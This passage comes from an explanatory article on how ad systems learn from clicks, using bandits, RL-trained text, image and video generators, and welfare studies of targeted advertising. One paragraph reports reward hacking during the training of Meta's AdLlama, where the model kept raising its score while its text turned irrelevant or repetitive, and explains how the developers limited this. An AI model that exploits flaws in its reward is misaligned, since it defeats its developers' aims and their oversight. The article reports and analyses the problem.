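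*Fatigue-Aware Ad Creative Selection* (2019) describes a system for game ads that combines Thompson sampling with a rule for showing new creatives. If there are five creatives, for example, a new one has a one-in-five chance of being shown.

### Different ads for different people

The totals for A and B may hide differences between groups of viewers. Suppose they break down by age as follows.

| Viewers | Creative A | Creative B | A's share of the next impressions |
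|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 3 clicks in 10 | 0 clicks in 10 | 95% |
| 40 and over | 0 clicks in 10 | 1 click in 10 | 24% |
| Everyone | 3 clicks in 20 | 1 click in 20 | 83% |

A contextual version of Thompson sampling keeps separate curves for each group, so it mostly shows A to younger people and B to older ones. Dividing the audience into smaller groups leaves less evidence about each, and in this example a single click is enough to give B three-quarters of the older group's impressions. The reward can also include costs. In *Online Evaluation of Audiences for Targeted Advertising via Bandit Experiments* (2019), the payoff is the value of a click times the CTR, minus the average cost of showing that creative to that group, so a cheaper creative can beat one that gets more clicks.

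Pinterest's PinDCO (Hao, Liu and colleagues, *PinDCO*, 2026) uses a neural network instead of separate counts. The network predicts how each image, title and layout would change an ad's CTR, given the viewer's demographics, shopping intent and past activity, and details such as the time of day. PinDCO explores using ε-greedy, a simpler rule than Thompson sampling. It shows the highest-scoring creative with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With five creatives and ε at 0.1, the highest-scoring creative gets 90% of impressions and each of the others gets 2.5%.

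In live tests, PinDCO raised the click-through rate of all ads on Pinterest by 3.09% compared with a simple rule that ignored the viewer. Pinterest has since launched it. People with strong shopping intent more often saw layouts with several product pictures, while casual browsers more often saw one large image. Several pictures may well help shoppers compare products.

Hao and colleagues also measured how ads affected the rest of the page. Pinterest arranges posts in columns, so a tall ad pushes everything below it further down. Two simpler ways of choosing creatives raised ad CTR by 1.49% and 1.70%, but visits in which people clicked, saved or interacted with something fell by 0.24% and 0.12%. PinDCO lowers the score of tall creatives, and under it such visits rose by 0.04%, a tiny increase reported without a confidence interval. This measure also counts clicks on ads, so it doesn't measure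 welfare, but it can show when an ad draws attention away from what people came to see.

### Ads without a track record

Image generators and language models can produce far more ad creatives than a platform has impressions to test them with. *Exploratory Creative Pre-Ranking* (Han, Moparthi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem at Roblox, a gaming platform where most of the ads it studies promote games. In the paper's data, about 17% of candidate creatives had no relevant impressions.

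Their system fills the gap with results from the same campaign, or failing that from the same game, the same audience segment or the whole platform. The reward is the play-through rate, the share of impressions after which the viewer enters the advertised game. For each creative, the system calculates

estimated rate = (κ × campaign's rate + plays) ÷ (κ + impressions)

The constant κ, which the system derives from old logs, is the number of impressions at which a creative's own record counts as much as the campaign's. Suppose the campaign's rate is 2% and κ is 200. A new creative with five plays in 50 impressions has a raw rate of 10%, but its estimated rate is (4 + 5) ÷ 250, or 3.6%. A lucky start therefore has less influence than it did in the example with A and B.

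The system then makes one Thompson draw per creative and passes a shortlist to a larger model, which makes the final choice for each user. The draw is random so that untested creatives sometimes reach the shortlist. When Han and colleagues replayed logged traffic, the shortlist raised the predicted play-through rate by 8.14% compared with one random creative per campaign. Ranking creatives by their estimated rates, with no random draw, raised it by 9.51%. The difference of 1.37 percentage points is the short-term loss from exploration. A replay cannot measure the long-term benefit, because what the system learns in it cannot change later choices.

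### How an audience forms without anyone choosing it

Learning from feedback can also narrow an audience that the advertiser left open. Suppose an ad for a language course targets all adults, and its first 1,000 impressions are split equally between men and women. Men click four times and women six, so the estimated CTRs are 0.8% and 1.2%. At a bid of $1 per click, 1,000 impressions are worth $8 for men and $12 for women. If the best rival ad is worth $10 per 1,000 impressions for either group, and the ads' quality scores are equal, the course's ad now wins every auction for women and loses every auction for men.

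Women made 60% of the clicks and now get all the impressions. The estimate for men will stay at 0.8%, because the ad is no longer shown to men and no new data can correct it. The original difference may have been chance. Even if men and women are equally interested, ten clicks will split unevenly about three times in four.

Real auctions are less extreme because rival bids vary from one impression to the next. Large platforms also train their prediction models on many other ads, so a few early clicks matter less. But the predictions for a new campaign then reflect who clicked on similar ads in the past, so its audience may be skewed from the first impression.

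The choice of creative can strengthen the effect. Suppose women prefer one picture for the course, men prefer another, and women happen to respond first. A bandit that ignores context will shift impressions to the picture women prefer. Most of its data about men will then come from an ad that doesn't appeal to them, so men will look uninterested in the course itself.

Advertisers have lost some of their tools for countering this. Rijo reports that Meta's automated shopping campaigns launched in 2022 with automatic testing of up to 150 combinations of creative elements. In January 2025 Meta removed detailed targeting exclusions, which had let advertisers rule out people with particular interests or characteristics. Meta cited 22% better performance without them, but that figure measures results for advertisers and doesn't cover the effects on people who see the ads.

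### Teaching a language model what gets clicks

Meta's ad software includes Text Generation, a tool that uses a language model to suggest variations of a text the advertiser enters. The advertiser can select up to five, edit them or ignore them. The first version, released in November 2023, imitated example rewrites made under instructions such as "make clear" and "pose as a question". *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a later version that Meta trained to write text that attracts clicks.

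The training data came from an older feature that lets advertisers run several human-written texts with the same image and targeting. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions, formed about 7 million pairs that differed only in the main text, and labelled the text with the higher CTR in each pair as preferred. They attribute the difference in CTR to the wording, but the feature also optimises which version people see, so part of the difference may come from who saw each text.

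They then trained a reward model, a network that gives each text a score r. The scores translate into a probability that text 1 gets the higher CTR:

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the texts score 1.2 and 0.7, the first has a 62% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed winners as likely as possible. Jiang and colleagues also tried predicting each text's click-through rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

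On pairs left out of its training, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Noise in the labels limits how high this score can go. At a CTR of 3%, a text with 2,000 impressions gets about 60 clicks. A text that is truly 5% better would still get fewer clicks than its rival nearly four times in ten, so even a model that always picked the better text would often be marked wrong.

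In the last stage, the language model wrote new variations, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring texts more likely. PPO makes many small adjustments, in this case to increase the average value of

score − β × drift − α × length

Drift, formally called Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's word choices have moved from those of the original model. Length is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) that the model writes. The weights β and α set the size of the penalties for drift and length, respectively. Suppose β is 0.1 and α is 0.01. A text with a score of 2.0, a drift of 5 and a length of 60 is worth 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. A text with a lower score of 1.8, but a drift of 2 and a length of 40, is worth 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 1.2, so PPO favours the second text.

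Jiang and colleagues added the length penalty because the model tended to write too much. Even with both penalties, scores kept rising after the model had begun to produce irrelevant or repetitive text. This is reward hacking, in which a learner exploits flaws in its reward instead of doing the task better. To limit it, they monitored training with a second reward model built from different data, had people compare a small sample of texts, and used both checks to choose which saved version of the model to release.

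### What ten weeks on Facebook showed

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or an improved version of the imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations in that time. Jiang and colleagues compared the two groups on each advertiser's CTR in Facebook's mobile feed, across all the ads it created to prompt an immediate response, such as a click or purchase.

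The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, rising from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.0296). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. A simpler comparison of total clicks and impressions gave 3.04% for the imitation model and 3.44% for AdLlama. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, an average of 19.9 each compared with 16.8, but about the same number of ads.

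The test compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how AdLlama compares with a human writer. Better wording may not explain the whole gain, because Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, and the AdLlama group gave it more variations to choose from.

Meta trained AdLlama offline on old ads in a single round. It did not feed the results of AdLlama's own texts back into the model, although Jiang and colleagues suggest this as a next step. They say they used clicks as a stand-in for the real goal, conversions, because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal.

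Neither the paper nor its appendices report any measure of whether the ads were accurate, how many people complained or whether buyers were satisfied. The appendices mention that the machine-written examples used to train the imitation models contained more invented details than the human-written ones, but give no error rate for AdLlama. Jiang and colleagues discuss satisfaction only among advertisers, and infer it from the extra variations.

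Advertisers have to select each text before it runs, and because they know the product, they can catch false claims. But they also want sales, and the experiment didn't measure how carefully they checked. It therefore doesn't show whether training on clicks makes ads more deceptive.

### Learning from the system's own titles

Alibaba has trained a model on the results of its own texts, a step that Meta left for later. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, started with product titles on Alibaba's shopping platform. Texts from a language model given simple instructions had a CTR 9.83% below that of the human-written titles.

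To get better candidates, the researchers had a model write five titles in the style of successful ones for each of 200,000 products. They showed these million titles alongside the human-written ones for two weeks, on 5% of the platform's traffic. About 500,000 of the model's titles beat their human-written counterparts, and the researchers paired each with the title it beat to use as training data.

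The model learned from these pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For each pair, DPO tries to increase

log(new probability of winner ÷ old probability of winner) − log(new probability of loser ÷ old probability of loser)

The probabilities are the model's chances of writing each title after and before training. If training doubles the winning title's probability and halves the losing title's, the expression rises from 0 to about 1.4.

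Many of the apparent winners were due to luck. In a separate check, models trained on products with at most 100 page views picked the better title 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for those trained on products with more than 500. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the test twice in parallel, on two separate groups of users. They gave a pair of titles full weight if the same title won in both groups and half weight if it didn't. They also gave more weight to larger improvements.

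In a new two-week test on a million other products, titles from the trained model had a CTR 4.76% higher than human-written ones, compared with 3.48% for ordinary DPO. Alibaba has used the system since late 2024, with a gain of 1.11% across all traffic. Chen and colleagues describe many of the human-written titles as stuffed with keywords and hard to read, so some of the extra clicks may come from clearer titles.

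### Images that evolve with clicks

Work on images started later. *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) takes broadly the same approach as AdLlama, training a reward model on users' clicks and then using RL to adjust the image generator. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Creatives with Clicks*, argue that this wastes information, because when an image with a good background and a cluttered caption does badly, the training penalises the background as well as the caption.

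A system built at the Chinese online retailer JD.com edits existing ads. Its developers first had an AI model describe more than 550,000 ad images using 51 attributes, such as layout, font and background, and found that 28 of them were related to click-through rate. A second model learned to suggest edits by comparing more and less successful images of the same product. JD.com then ran the edited images as live ads and used 68,704 pairs of better and worse suggestions to train the second model further with direct preference optimization (DPO).

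In a one-week experiment with about 20 million impressions, the edited images had a CTR 6.86% higher than the originals. Edits suggested by Google's Gemini, without training on JD.com's clicks, raised CTR by 5.52%, so most of the gain didn't require a feedback loop. Ordinary DPO on the click data raised it by only 0.68%. Zhang and colleagues found that the model trained this way had become sensitive to the order in which edits were listed, which doesn't affect the finished image. They added a penalty for treating reordered lists differently, and the gain rose to 6.86%. That is a surprisingly large effect for one penalty, and the results have no confidence intervals.

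Professionals reviewed every edited image before it ran, checking its visual quality and whether the product and background fitted together. An image could pass both checks and still give an unfair impression of the product.

Other researchers are dividing the audience into smaller groups. *One Size, Many Fits* (2026) trains an image generator on the click preferences of separate user groups, and *Design Your Ad* (2026) covers personalised images and text. Such tools can make ads for an audience the feedback loop has already formed, and so attract more of the same people.

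### Videos, and a separate reward for quality

TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has tested a system that plans video ads. In *AgenticGen*, Bu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained one model to choose a strategy, such as re-editing an advertiser's clips or generating new footage, and to write detailed instructions for the video software.

They reserved some of TikTok's traffic and showed 12 generated videos per product at random, bypassing the usual ad ranking. Random display avoids the weakness in AdLlama's data, where the software may have shown different texts to different kinds of people. Each video needed at least 1,000 impressions to count. They then trained a reward model on the best and worst videos for each product.

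Bu and colleagues recognised that clickbait videos can attract clicks, so they trained a second reward model on human judgements of quality, including whether a video is logical and consistent with the product. Three people compared each pair of videos, and the team trained the model only on unanimous verdicts. The final training combined both rewards. In live tests, the click-through rate rose by 2.72% and the conversion rate by 2.63% compared with the same system before it learned from feedback. TikTok's own advertising experts set the quality standards, so they reflect what the company considers a good ad.

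The Chinese video platform Kuaishou goes further with personalisation. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, use a person's viewing history and the video they are currently watching to infer their interests, unspoken needs and habits as a buyer, such as following trends or looking for low prices. A language model then writes a video script for that person. Its RL reward does not include clicks:

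reward = 0.3 × structure + 0.4 × fit with the person + 0.3 × fit with the product

Fixed rules score the script's structure, and another language model scores its personal fit and its product accuracy, which includes whether it exaggerates. But because the total is a weighted sum, a high score in one part can make up for a low score in another. For example, a script that scores 0.9 for structure, 0.9 for personal fit and 0.5 for accuracy gets a total of 0.78, the same as one that scores 0.9 for structure, 0.6 for personal fit and 0.9 for accuracy. Requiring a minimum accuracy score would prevent this.

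### What is in use, and how fast it learns

The table shows which systems were in regular use when their developers described them. The gains aren't directly comparable, since each is measured against a different baseline.

| System | What it decides | Source of the reward | Gain in CTR, and compared with what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox (Han and colleagues) | Which creatives reach the final ranking | Entries into advertised games | 8.14% in predicted play-through rate, against random choice | In production |
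| PinDCO (Hao and colleagues) | Which creative each person sees | Engagement with ads | 3.09%, against a simple rule | In production |
| AdLlama (Jiang and colleagues) | Suggested ad texts | Clicks on human-written ads | 6.7%, against an imitation model | Deployed in a ten-week test |
| Alibaba (Chen and colleagues) | Product titles | Clicks on its own titles | 1.11%, against human-written titles | In production since late 2024 |
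| JD.com (Zhang and colleagues) | Edits to ad images | Clicks on its own images | 6.86%, against the original images | One-week experiment |
| AgenticGen (Bu and colleagues) | Plans for video ads | Clicks on its own videos, human ratings | 2.72%, against the system before feedback | Live experiment |
| MAPS (Wang and colleagues) | Personalised video scripts | Fixed rules, a language model's ratings | 2.87%, against another generative system | Live experiment in one setting |

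Systems that choose among finished ads can learn almost continuously. Roblox updates a creative's counts with every impression, although it recalculates the broader averages only periodically. But models that generate ads learn in rounds. Bu and colleagues explain that each video has to run for some time before its click-through rate is reliable, which rules out ordinary online RL. Alibaba's rounds involved two weeks of testing.

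*NextAds* (Xu, Zhu and Xia, 2026) proposes a faster loop in which a video ad changes from one impression to the next and tells a story over several showings. MAPS implements a version of this. After someone sees an ad, one part of the system interprets their reaction and revises their profile or the script, without retraining the underlying model. Someone who scrolls past an ad may then see a rewritten version.

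## Can a campaign perform better and leave consumers worse off?

Almost all the systems described so far learn from clicks or purchases. If people respond to an ad because it is useful to them, software that gets more responses also does more good. That is often true, but it depends on conditions that don't have to hold for an ad system to earn its reward.

### The case for trusting the response

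An ad can tell people about a product they did not know existed, or save them time comparing shops. Economists call the time and effort of finding the right product search costs. *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2026) reviews the research on ads targeted by people's online behaviour. The three researchers mostly side with the industry's critics, but still find evidence that such ads reduce search costs.

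A purchase is also some evidence of benefit. Someone who pays $60 for a blender presumably expects it to be worth at least $60 to her, and she knows her own needs better than a regulator does. If she buys from the same shop again, the evidence is stronger, because by then she knows what she got the first time.

Ads can also help small sellers find customers, and so increase competition. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that when digital ads became less effective, US markets became more concentrated and prices rose. LaMontagne's *The FTC, Consumer Data Collection, and the Future of Online Advertising* describes related data that Nils Wernerfelt of Northwestern University presented in February 2026 at a workshop of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. The data showed that Apple's limits on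 tracking had raised the cost of winning a customer by 37% for the median advertiser, although his study focused on advertisers who depended heavily on Facebook.

Finally, ads fund free services. They bring in about 97% of Facebook's revenue, according to Moradi and colleagues. This is a good reason to have ads, but not to optimise them for response alone, because a misleading ad funds Facebook just as well as an honest one.

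### What has to be true

Purchases may rise because ads lower search costs, as the economist George Stigler argued in 1961, or because ads persuade people to buy things they do not need, as John Kenneth Galbraith argued in 1958. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite both economists to argue that we cannot tell from a rise in purchases alone whether consumers gained.

Consumer surplus, the usual measure of consumers' gains in money, includes what the purchase count leaves out:

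consumer surplus = Σ over buyers (value to the buyer − price) − Σ over viewers (cost of seeing the ad)

"Value" here means what the product is worth to a buyer who knows what it is. A campaign's records contain the price and the number of buyers, but not the value or the burden of seeing the ad. Purchases are a good proxy for surplus only under four conditions.

Buyers have to be informed, and the man who bought a blender to crush ice was not. Software that counts only conversions will favour anything that helps people understand a product, but also anything that makes them overestimate it.

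Consumers' preferences can be used to measure their welfare only if those preferences are stable. Suppose a man would have paid $50 for a certain watch, and after a month of ads showing it on people he admires, he pays $200. He has done well judged by his new tastes, but he has lost $150 judged by his old ones. Using the preferences he would have if he were fully informed only partly solves this problem, because he may have known every fact about the watch both before and after the campaign.

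For a purchase to leave consumers better off, they must not regret it. A woman who is saving for a holiday may know what a third pair of trainers is worth to her and still buy them at midnight, against her plans. If she returns them, the seller can correct its record of the sale, but returns take effort and many people won't bother.

For better campaign performance to mean that consumers are better off, people who do not respond to the ads must lose nothing. But when three impressions in a thousand lead to a purchase, the other 997 still take up some of people's time and attention.

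No market, online or offline, fully meets all four conditions, so the important questions are how far a campaign falls short of them and whether optimising it makes the shortfall bigger.

### Two ads for one product

Suppose an advertiser tries two ads for the same product, each on 100,000 impressions. Ad A describes the product accurately, though a few buyers still misunderstand it. Ad B exaggerates. All the numbers are invented.

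| | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 310 | 330 |
| Share of buyers misled | 5% | 15% |
| Gain to a satisfied buyer | $10 | $10 |
| Loss to a misled buyer | $30 | $30 |
| Average gain per buyer | $8 | $4 |
| Consumer surplus | $2,480 | $1,320 |

Ad B brings 6.5% more purchases and 47% less consumer surplus. If it misled only 5% of its buyers, as ad A does, its surplus would be $2,640 and consumers would gain from the switch. The two ads are equally good for consumers when

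330 × ($10 − $40 × share misled) = $2,480

which gives a share of about 6.2%. The 20 extra purchases therefore make up for an increase of only about 1.2 percentage points in the share of misled buyers.

A bandit algorithm rewarded for purchases would eventually give ad B nearly all the impressions. This would happen even if nobody at the platform or the advertiser wanted to deceive people, as long as a person or a language model had written the exaggerated version and the software had tried it.

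If every misled buyer returned the product and the software counted only the purchases people kept, ad A would win by about 295 to 281. But if fewer than about 59% of misled buyers return it, ad B still wins.

Repeat purchases can also favour ad A. Suppose misled buyers never return, while satisfied buyers buy again at the same price. Ad A then brings more total sales if satisfied buyers make more than about 1.4 further purchases each. A learner could discover this only if its planning horizon is long enough. With the discount factor in Meta's bidding system, a purchase 30 days later counts for about 0.02% of its value.

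The table also leaves out the people who saw the ads and bought nothing. If each impression takes one cent's worth of the viewer's attention, the surplus falls by $1,000 for each ad, to $1,480 for ad A and $320 for ad B. At two cents, ad B leaves consumers worse off overall, while ad A still benefits them.

### When people act on impulse

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a gap between performance and consumer welfare can appear even when a platform's only goal is to make its users happy. The paper compares the platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips, so the host refills the bowl to please the guest, who may have been hoping that somebody would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

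Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as having two minds. The impulsive mind reacts only to the item in front of it, such as a post or a video. The thoughtful mind looks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform at all. In their model, the thoughtful mind's preferences count as the person's real ones.

Each item is worth v on average to the thoughtful mind, while the same time spent elsewhere is worth W. After each item, there is a probability q that the person still wants more. Otherwise she has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to her. There is also a probability p that an item appeals to the impulsive mind, in which case she moves on to the next one whether she wants to or not. These assumptions imply that

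net value of a visit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

The person sees an average of 1 ÷ (1 − q) items she wants and gains v − W from each. She then sees another p ÷ (1 − p) items she does not want and loses time worth W on each. The platform observes only the total number of items. All the numbers in the table are invented, including the values of 1.5 for v and 1 for W.

| Version of the platform | p | Items wanted | Items not wanted | Length of visit | Net value |
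|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Even harder to put down | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the changes lengthen visits from 11 items to 14. One makes the user better off and the other removes three-quarters of the benefit she got from the original, but an experiment that measured only visit length would rate them equally. In the last row, a visit would leave her worse off than not visiting, so her thoughtful mind decides against it. Engagement therefore keeps rising as the platform becomes more compulsive, until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this to heavy users who announce that they are deleting their accounts.

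The user in the model is unusually wise because she knows the average value of the content and foresees her own impulses. A user who underestimated her impulses would keep coming back even though it left her worse off, and the platform would miss the warning her departure would have given.

The model is about posts and videos, but the same mistake is possible with ads. A system that chooses creatives by clicks can't distinguish clicks made out of interest from clicks made by reflex. A purchase should be a more reliable sign of interest because entering an address and paying gives people time to reconsider, although one-tap checkout shortens that time.

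### When a product looks better than it is

Other buyers think carefully and still get it wrong because the product is misleading. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models this case. A platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products, and the user slowly learns how good each one is. Some products are "glossy", meaning they have features that make them seem better than they are. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, an account published by the Brookings Institution, gives two examples, a product's appearance and biases that lead people to overrate some kinds of goods for a while. The platform has data on many similar users, so it can learn which products are glossy before any one user does.

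The users in the model reason sensibly. In their online appendix, Acemoglu and colleagues have them update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, so a user who keeps using a product and gets no bad news about it grows more confident in it.

In a simplified example, a shop sells 40 kitchen gadgets. Twenty are good, ten break in the first month, and ten are glossy ones that work well for a month and then fail. A buyer whose gadget has survived the month reasons that it is one of the 20 good ones or the ten glossy ones, so it has a two in three chance of being good. She is right if the shop picked the gadget at random. But if the shop knows from earlier customers which gadgets are glossy, and picked one of those because its maker pays more, the chance is zero.

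When the gloss wears off quickly, the platform can't profit from it for long, and users benefit from what the platform knows about quality. When the gloss lasts, the platform gains by exploiting it, and users end up worse off than they would have been without AI. A larger range of products, which would normally help consumers, increases the harm because it gives the platform more low-quality, glossy products to offer.

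The risk to consumers is probably higher with products whose flaws take longer to discover. A buyer can tell on the first day that a phone case doesn't fit, but may need months to find out that a dietary supplement or an online course in day trading doesn't work, and some buyers never do. An ad system that learns from purchases in the first week would treat all three products alike.

The platform in the model deliberately exploits gloss. Ad software could produce a similar pattern without estimating gloss separately, because whatever makes a product look good tends to raise its click-through rate, and training rewards a higher rate. Ali Makhdoumi, one of the model's developers, says in Duke Fuqua's *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers* that platforms can predict the forces behind impulse buying and may use them for gain. The theory shows when manipulation would be profitable, but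 it contains no data on how often platforms do it.

### When learning sellers lower prices

Learning algorithms can also help consumers in a way unrelated to better ads. Earlier simulations found that when competing sellers let RL set their prices, the programs can settle on high prices without communicating. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, studied what happens when the programs also set ad bids.

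In the basic version of the model, two sellers offer similar products on a site like Amazon. The search page has one sponsored position at the top, which the higher bidder usually wins, followed by two ordinary listings. Each seller also pays the site a commission on sales. Some shoppers read the whole page, while others look only at the top because searching takes them too much time or effort. The sellers use Q-learning, an RL method that estimates how much reward each combination of price and bid will bring over time.

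If many shoppers look only at the top listing, the sponsored position is valuable and competition drives up the bids for it. Sellers treat the ad cost as part of the cost of a sale, so they raise prices as it rises. Both sellers would be better off if they bid almost nothing and shared the market. In the simulations, the algorithms learned to keep their bids low, and consumers paid less than they would have under ordinary competition.

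Suppose two sellers each make humidifiers for $20 apiece and pay $1.50 per click. One click in five leads to a sale, so advertising costs $7.50 per sale. At a price of $40, a seller keeps $12.50 per sale before commission. If both sellers bid less and the price of a click falls to $0.50, advertising costs $2.50 per sale. A seller can then charge $37 and keep $14.50, and the lower price attracts shoppers who would have bought elsewhere. The site loses ad revenue but collects commission on the extra sales.

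The benefit depends on high search costs. When most shoppers compare everything, the top position is worth little, so sellers have less to gain from holding down bids and more to gain from holding up prices. Zhao and Berman also examined more than 2,000 Amazon search keywords and about two million products. The association between pricing algorithms and lower prices was stronger in markets with higher search costs. That fits the model, but it is a correlation, and they had to infer algorithm use from price patterns.

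Buyers gain in this model because they pay less, not because the ads become more honest or useful. The result also depends on who controls the price. *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu, 2023) studies managed campaigns in which the platform's mechanism both matches shoppers with products and sets prices. In these campaigns, the platform's own interests affect what people pay.

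### Facebook with and without ads

The best test of whether optimising for response hurts consumers would be to randomly assign people to an ad system trained on purchases or one trained on how satisfied buyers were months later. The two main studies of consumer welfare make cruder comparisons. One compares people who see ads with people who don't, and the other compares advertised products with what a search would have found.

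Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users in a holdout group that gets no ads in the main feed. Facebook assigns users to the group by ID number, and the assignment lasts as long as the account, so these people have never seen an ad there. They don't know they are in an experiment.

In March and April 2022, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked users from both groups, in 13 countries, whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for money. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from nine amounts between $5 and $100. To give people a reason to answer honestly, the researchers made some of the offers real. They emailed 381 people, of whom 113 stayed off Facebook for the month and were paid.

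From 53,083 answers, the researchers estimated that half of the users without ads would accept $31.95, and half of those with ads would accept $31.04. The difference of about 90 cents was not statistically significant (p = 0.43), with a 95% confidence interval from $3.06 less with ads to $1.25 more. They also found no significant difference within any region, or among light or heavy users.

This is good evidence that the typical user does not much mind the ads on Facebook, or gets something from them that makes up for the annoyance. Whether the remaining uncertainty is small depends on the comparison. A loss of $3.06 would be about a tenth of what people say Facebook is worth to them, but close to the $3.18 a month that Facebook was earning per user worldwide, although it earned $16.10 in the US and Canada.

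People shown ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. The ads may have annoyed them, led them to leave for shops, or replaced posts that would have kept them scrolling. By the logic of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, spending less time there could even be good for them.

There is little sign that the people who hated the ads most had already left Facebook and so missed the survey. The median user in both groups had been on Facebook for more than 11 years, and the medians differed by only 11 days. People may also overvalue a habit. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those people reported greater wellbeing and afterwards valued Facebook less. This casts more doubt on the $31 than on the difference between the groups, because habit affects both groups.

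The experiment can't show what would happen if Facebook removed ads for everyone, because the people in the holdout use a service that other people's ads pay for. The experiment also doesn't compare different kinds of targeting or different goals for the software, since the second group saw whatever ads Facebook normally shows.

Four of the paper's seven authors worked at Meta and had a financial interest in the company, and a fifth had been an employee during the research. The other two, Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis, had received unrestricted gifts from Meta. Only Meta could have provided such a holdout. The paper describes its methods and limits in detail, but outsiders can't easily repeat the study.

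### The advertised product and the search result

A buyer can be happy with a purchase and still have missed a better deal. For example, someone who pays $60 for a blender through an ad loses $5 if a quick search would have found it for $55. In *The Hidden Harms of Targeted Advertising by Algorithms*, Paterson, Chang and colleagues (2021) warn that targeting can narrow the range of products people see. A campaign's records don't include the products a buyer missed.

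To find out what people miss, Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2022), in *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare*, had 487 Americans visit randomly chosen news, entertainment and other websites on their own computers. The participants copied the links from ads for physical products, which yielded 1,169 products. For each one, research assistants looked for a competing product in Google's unpaid search results. About a week or more later, the participants rated the products from their own ads, the competing products and random products from other people's ads, without being told which was which.

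On average, the products from the search results were 10% cheaper than those in the ads, and their sellers had somewhat better ratings. Sellers in the ads more often had an F, the lowest grade, from the Better Business Bureau, which rates how companies deal with complaints. On the review site SiteJabber, they averaged 3.41 stars, compared with 3.53 for sellers in the search results. The difference is small, and the site had no reviews for about a quarter of the sellers in the ads.

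The price difference could reflect better products, and participants did expect slightly higher quality from the advertised ones. The researchers therefore looked separately at 609 products that several shops sold in identical form. The advertised price was 7.9% above the lowest price on the first page of search results, but 7.75% below the average price on that page. The paper's abstract mentions only that ads came with higher prices for identical products, which is true for a shopper who would otherwise find the cheapest offer but not for one who would pick a shop at random.

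For a lamp advertised at $43, these percentages mean a lowest price of about $40 and an average of about $47. If a buyer values her time at $20 an hour and takes ten minutes to find the $40 offer, she spends about $3.30 worth of time to save about $3. For a $430 armchair, the same ten minutes would save her about $30.

Participants found the advertised products more relevant than random ones and about as relevant as those from the search, but on average not very relevant. The ads did introduce people to smaller and less familiar sellers, which is a benefit when those sellers are good.

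Schnadower Mustri and colleagues repeated the study about a year later with roughly 490 people and got similar results. The new study also showed that the ads' advantage in relevance came from products people had already searched for, so to that extent the ads reminded people of products rather than informing them about new ones. The researchers then estimated consumer surplus from people's stated willingness to buy. Random products did worst, and search results did slightly better than ads once the estimate accounted for seller quality.

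The MacArthur and Sloan foundations supported the first study, so it lacks the Facebook experiment's ties to an ad company. But its participants said what they would buy without spending any money, and research assistants did the searching for them. The assistants took their search terms from the advertised products, so they relied on the ads to know what to look for. A person who had never seen the lamp might not have thought of looking for one. The finding about earlier searches weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

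### How both results can be right

The Facebook experiment measures what the platform is worth to its users, while Schnadower Mustri and colleagues measure what the advertised goods are worth to people who might buy them. Suppose a Facebook user sees the lamp, buys it for $43 and never learns that she could have had it for $40. She has lost $3, but she would not think to subtract it from the value of Facebook. If the lamp breaks, she may blame the shop instead of Facebook. Losses that people don't notice, or don't connect with the platform, will not affect how much money they would accept to give it up.

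The reverse is also possible. A user may like seeing ads for clothes she never buys, which would raise the value she puts on Facebook but would not affect a comparison of lamp prices.

The studies also cover different kinds of ads. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues used display ads on ordinary websites, viewed on desktop computers, and they warn in their 2024 slides that the results may not extend to mobile ads or social media. Facebook knows more about its users than most news sites do, which may help it find products they like or products they will overpay for.

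In slides from the FTC workshop, published with Collis's *Quantifying Injuries & Benefits to Consumers*, Cristobal Cheyre of Cornell University argued that the evidence on consumers is mixed, partly because studies measure different parts of welfare. Consumers can make a real saving in search costs, he argued, and still be harmed later by high prices, poor quality or fraud. The lamp buyer, for example, may have saved ten minutes but lost $3, while the campaign that reached her recorded a $43 sale.

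## Does optimising for response lead to manipulation?

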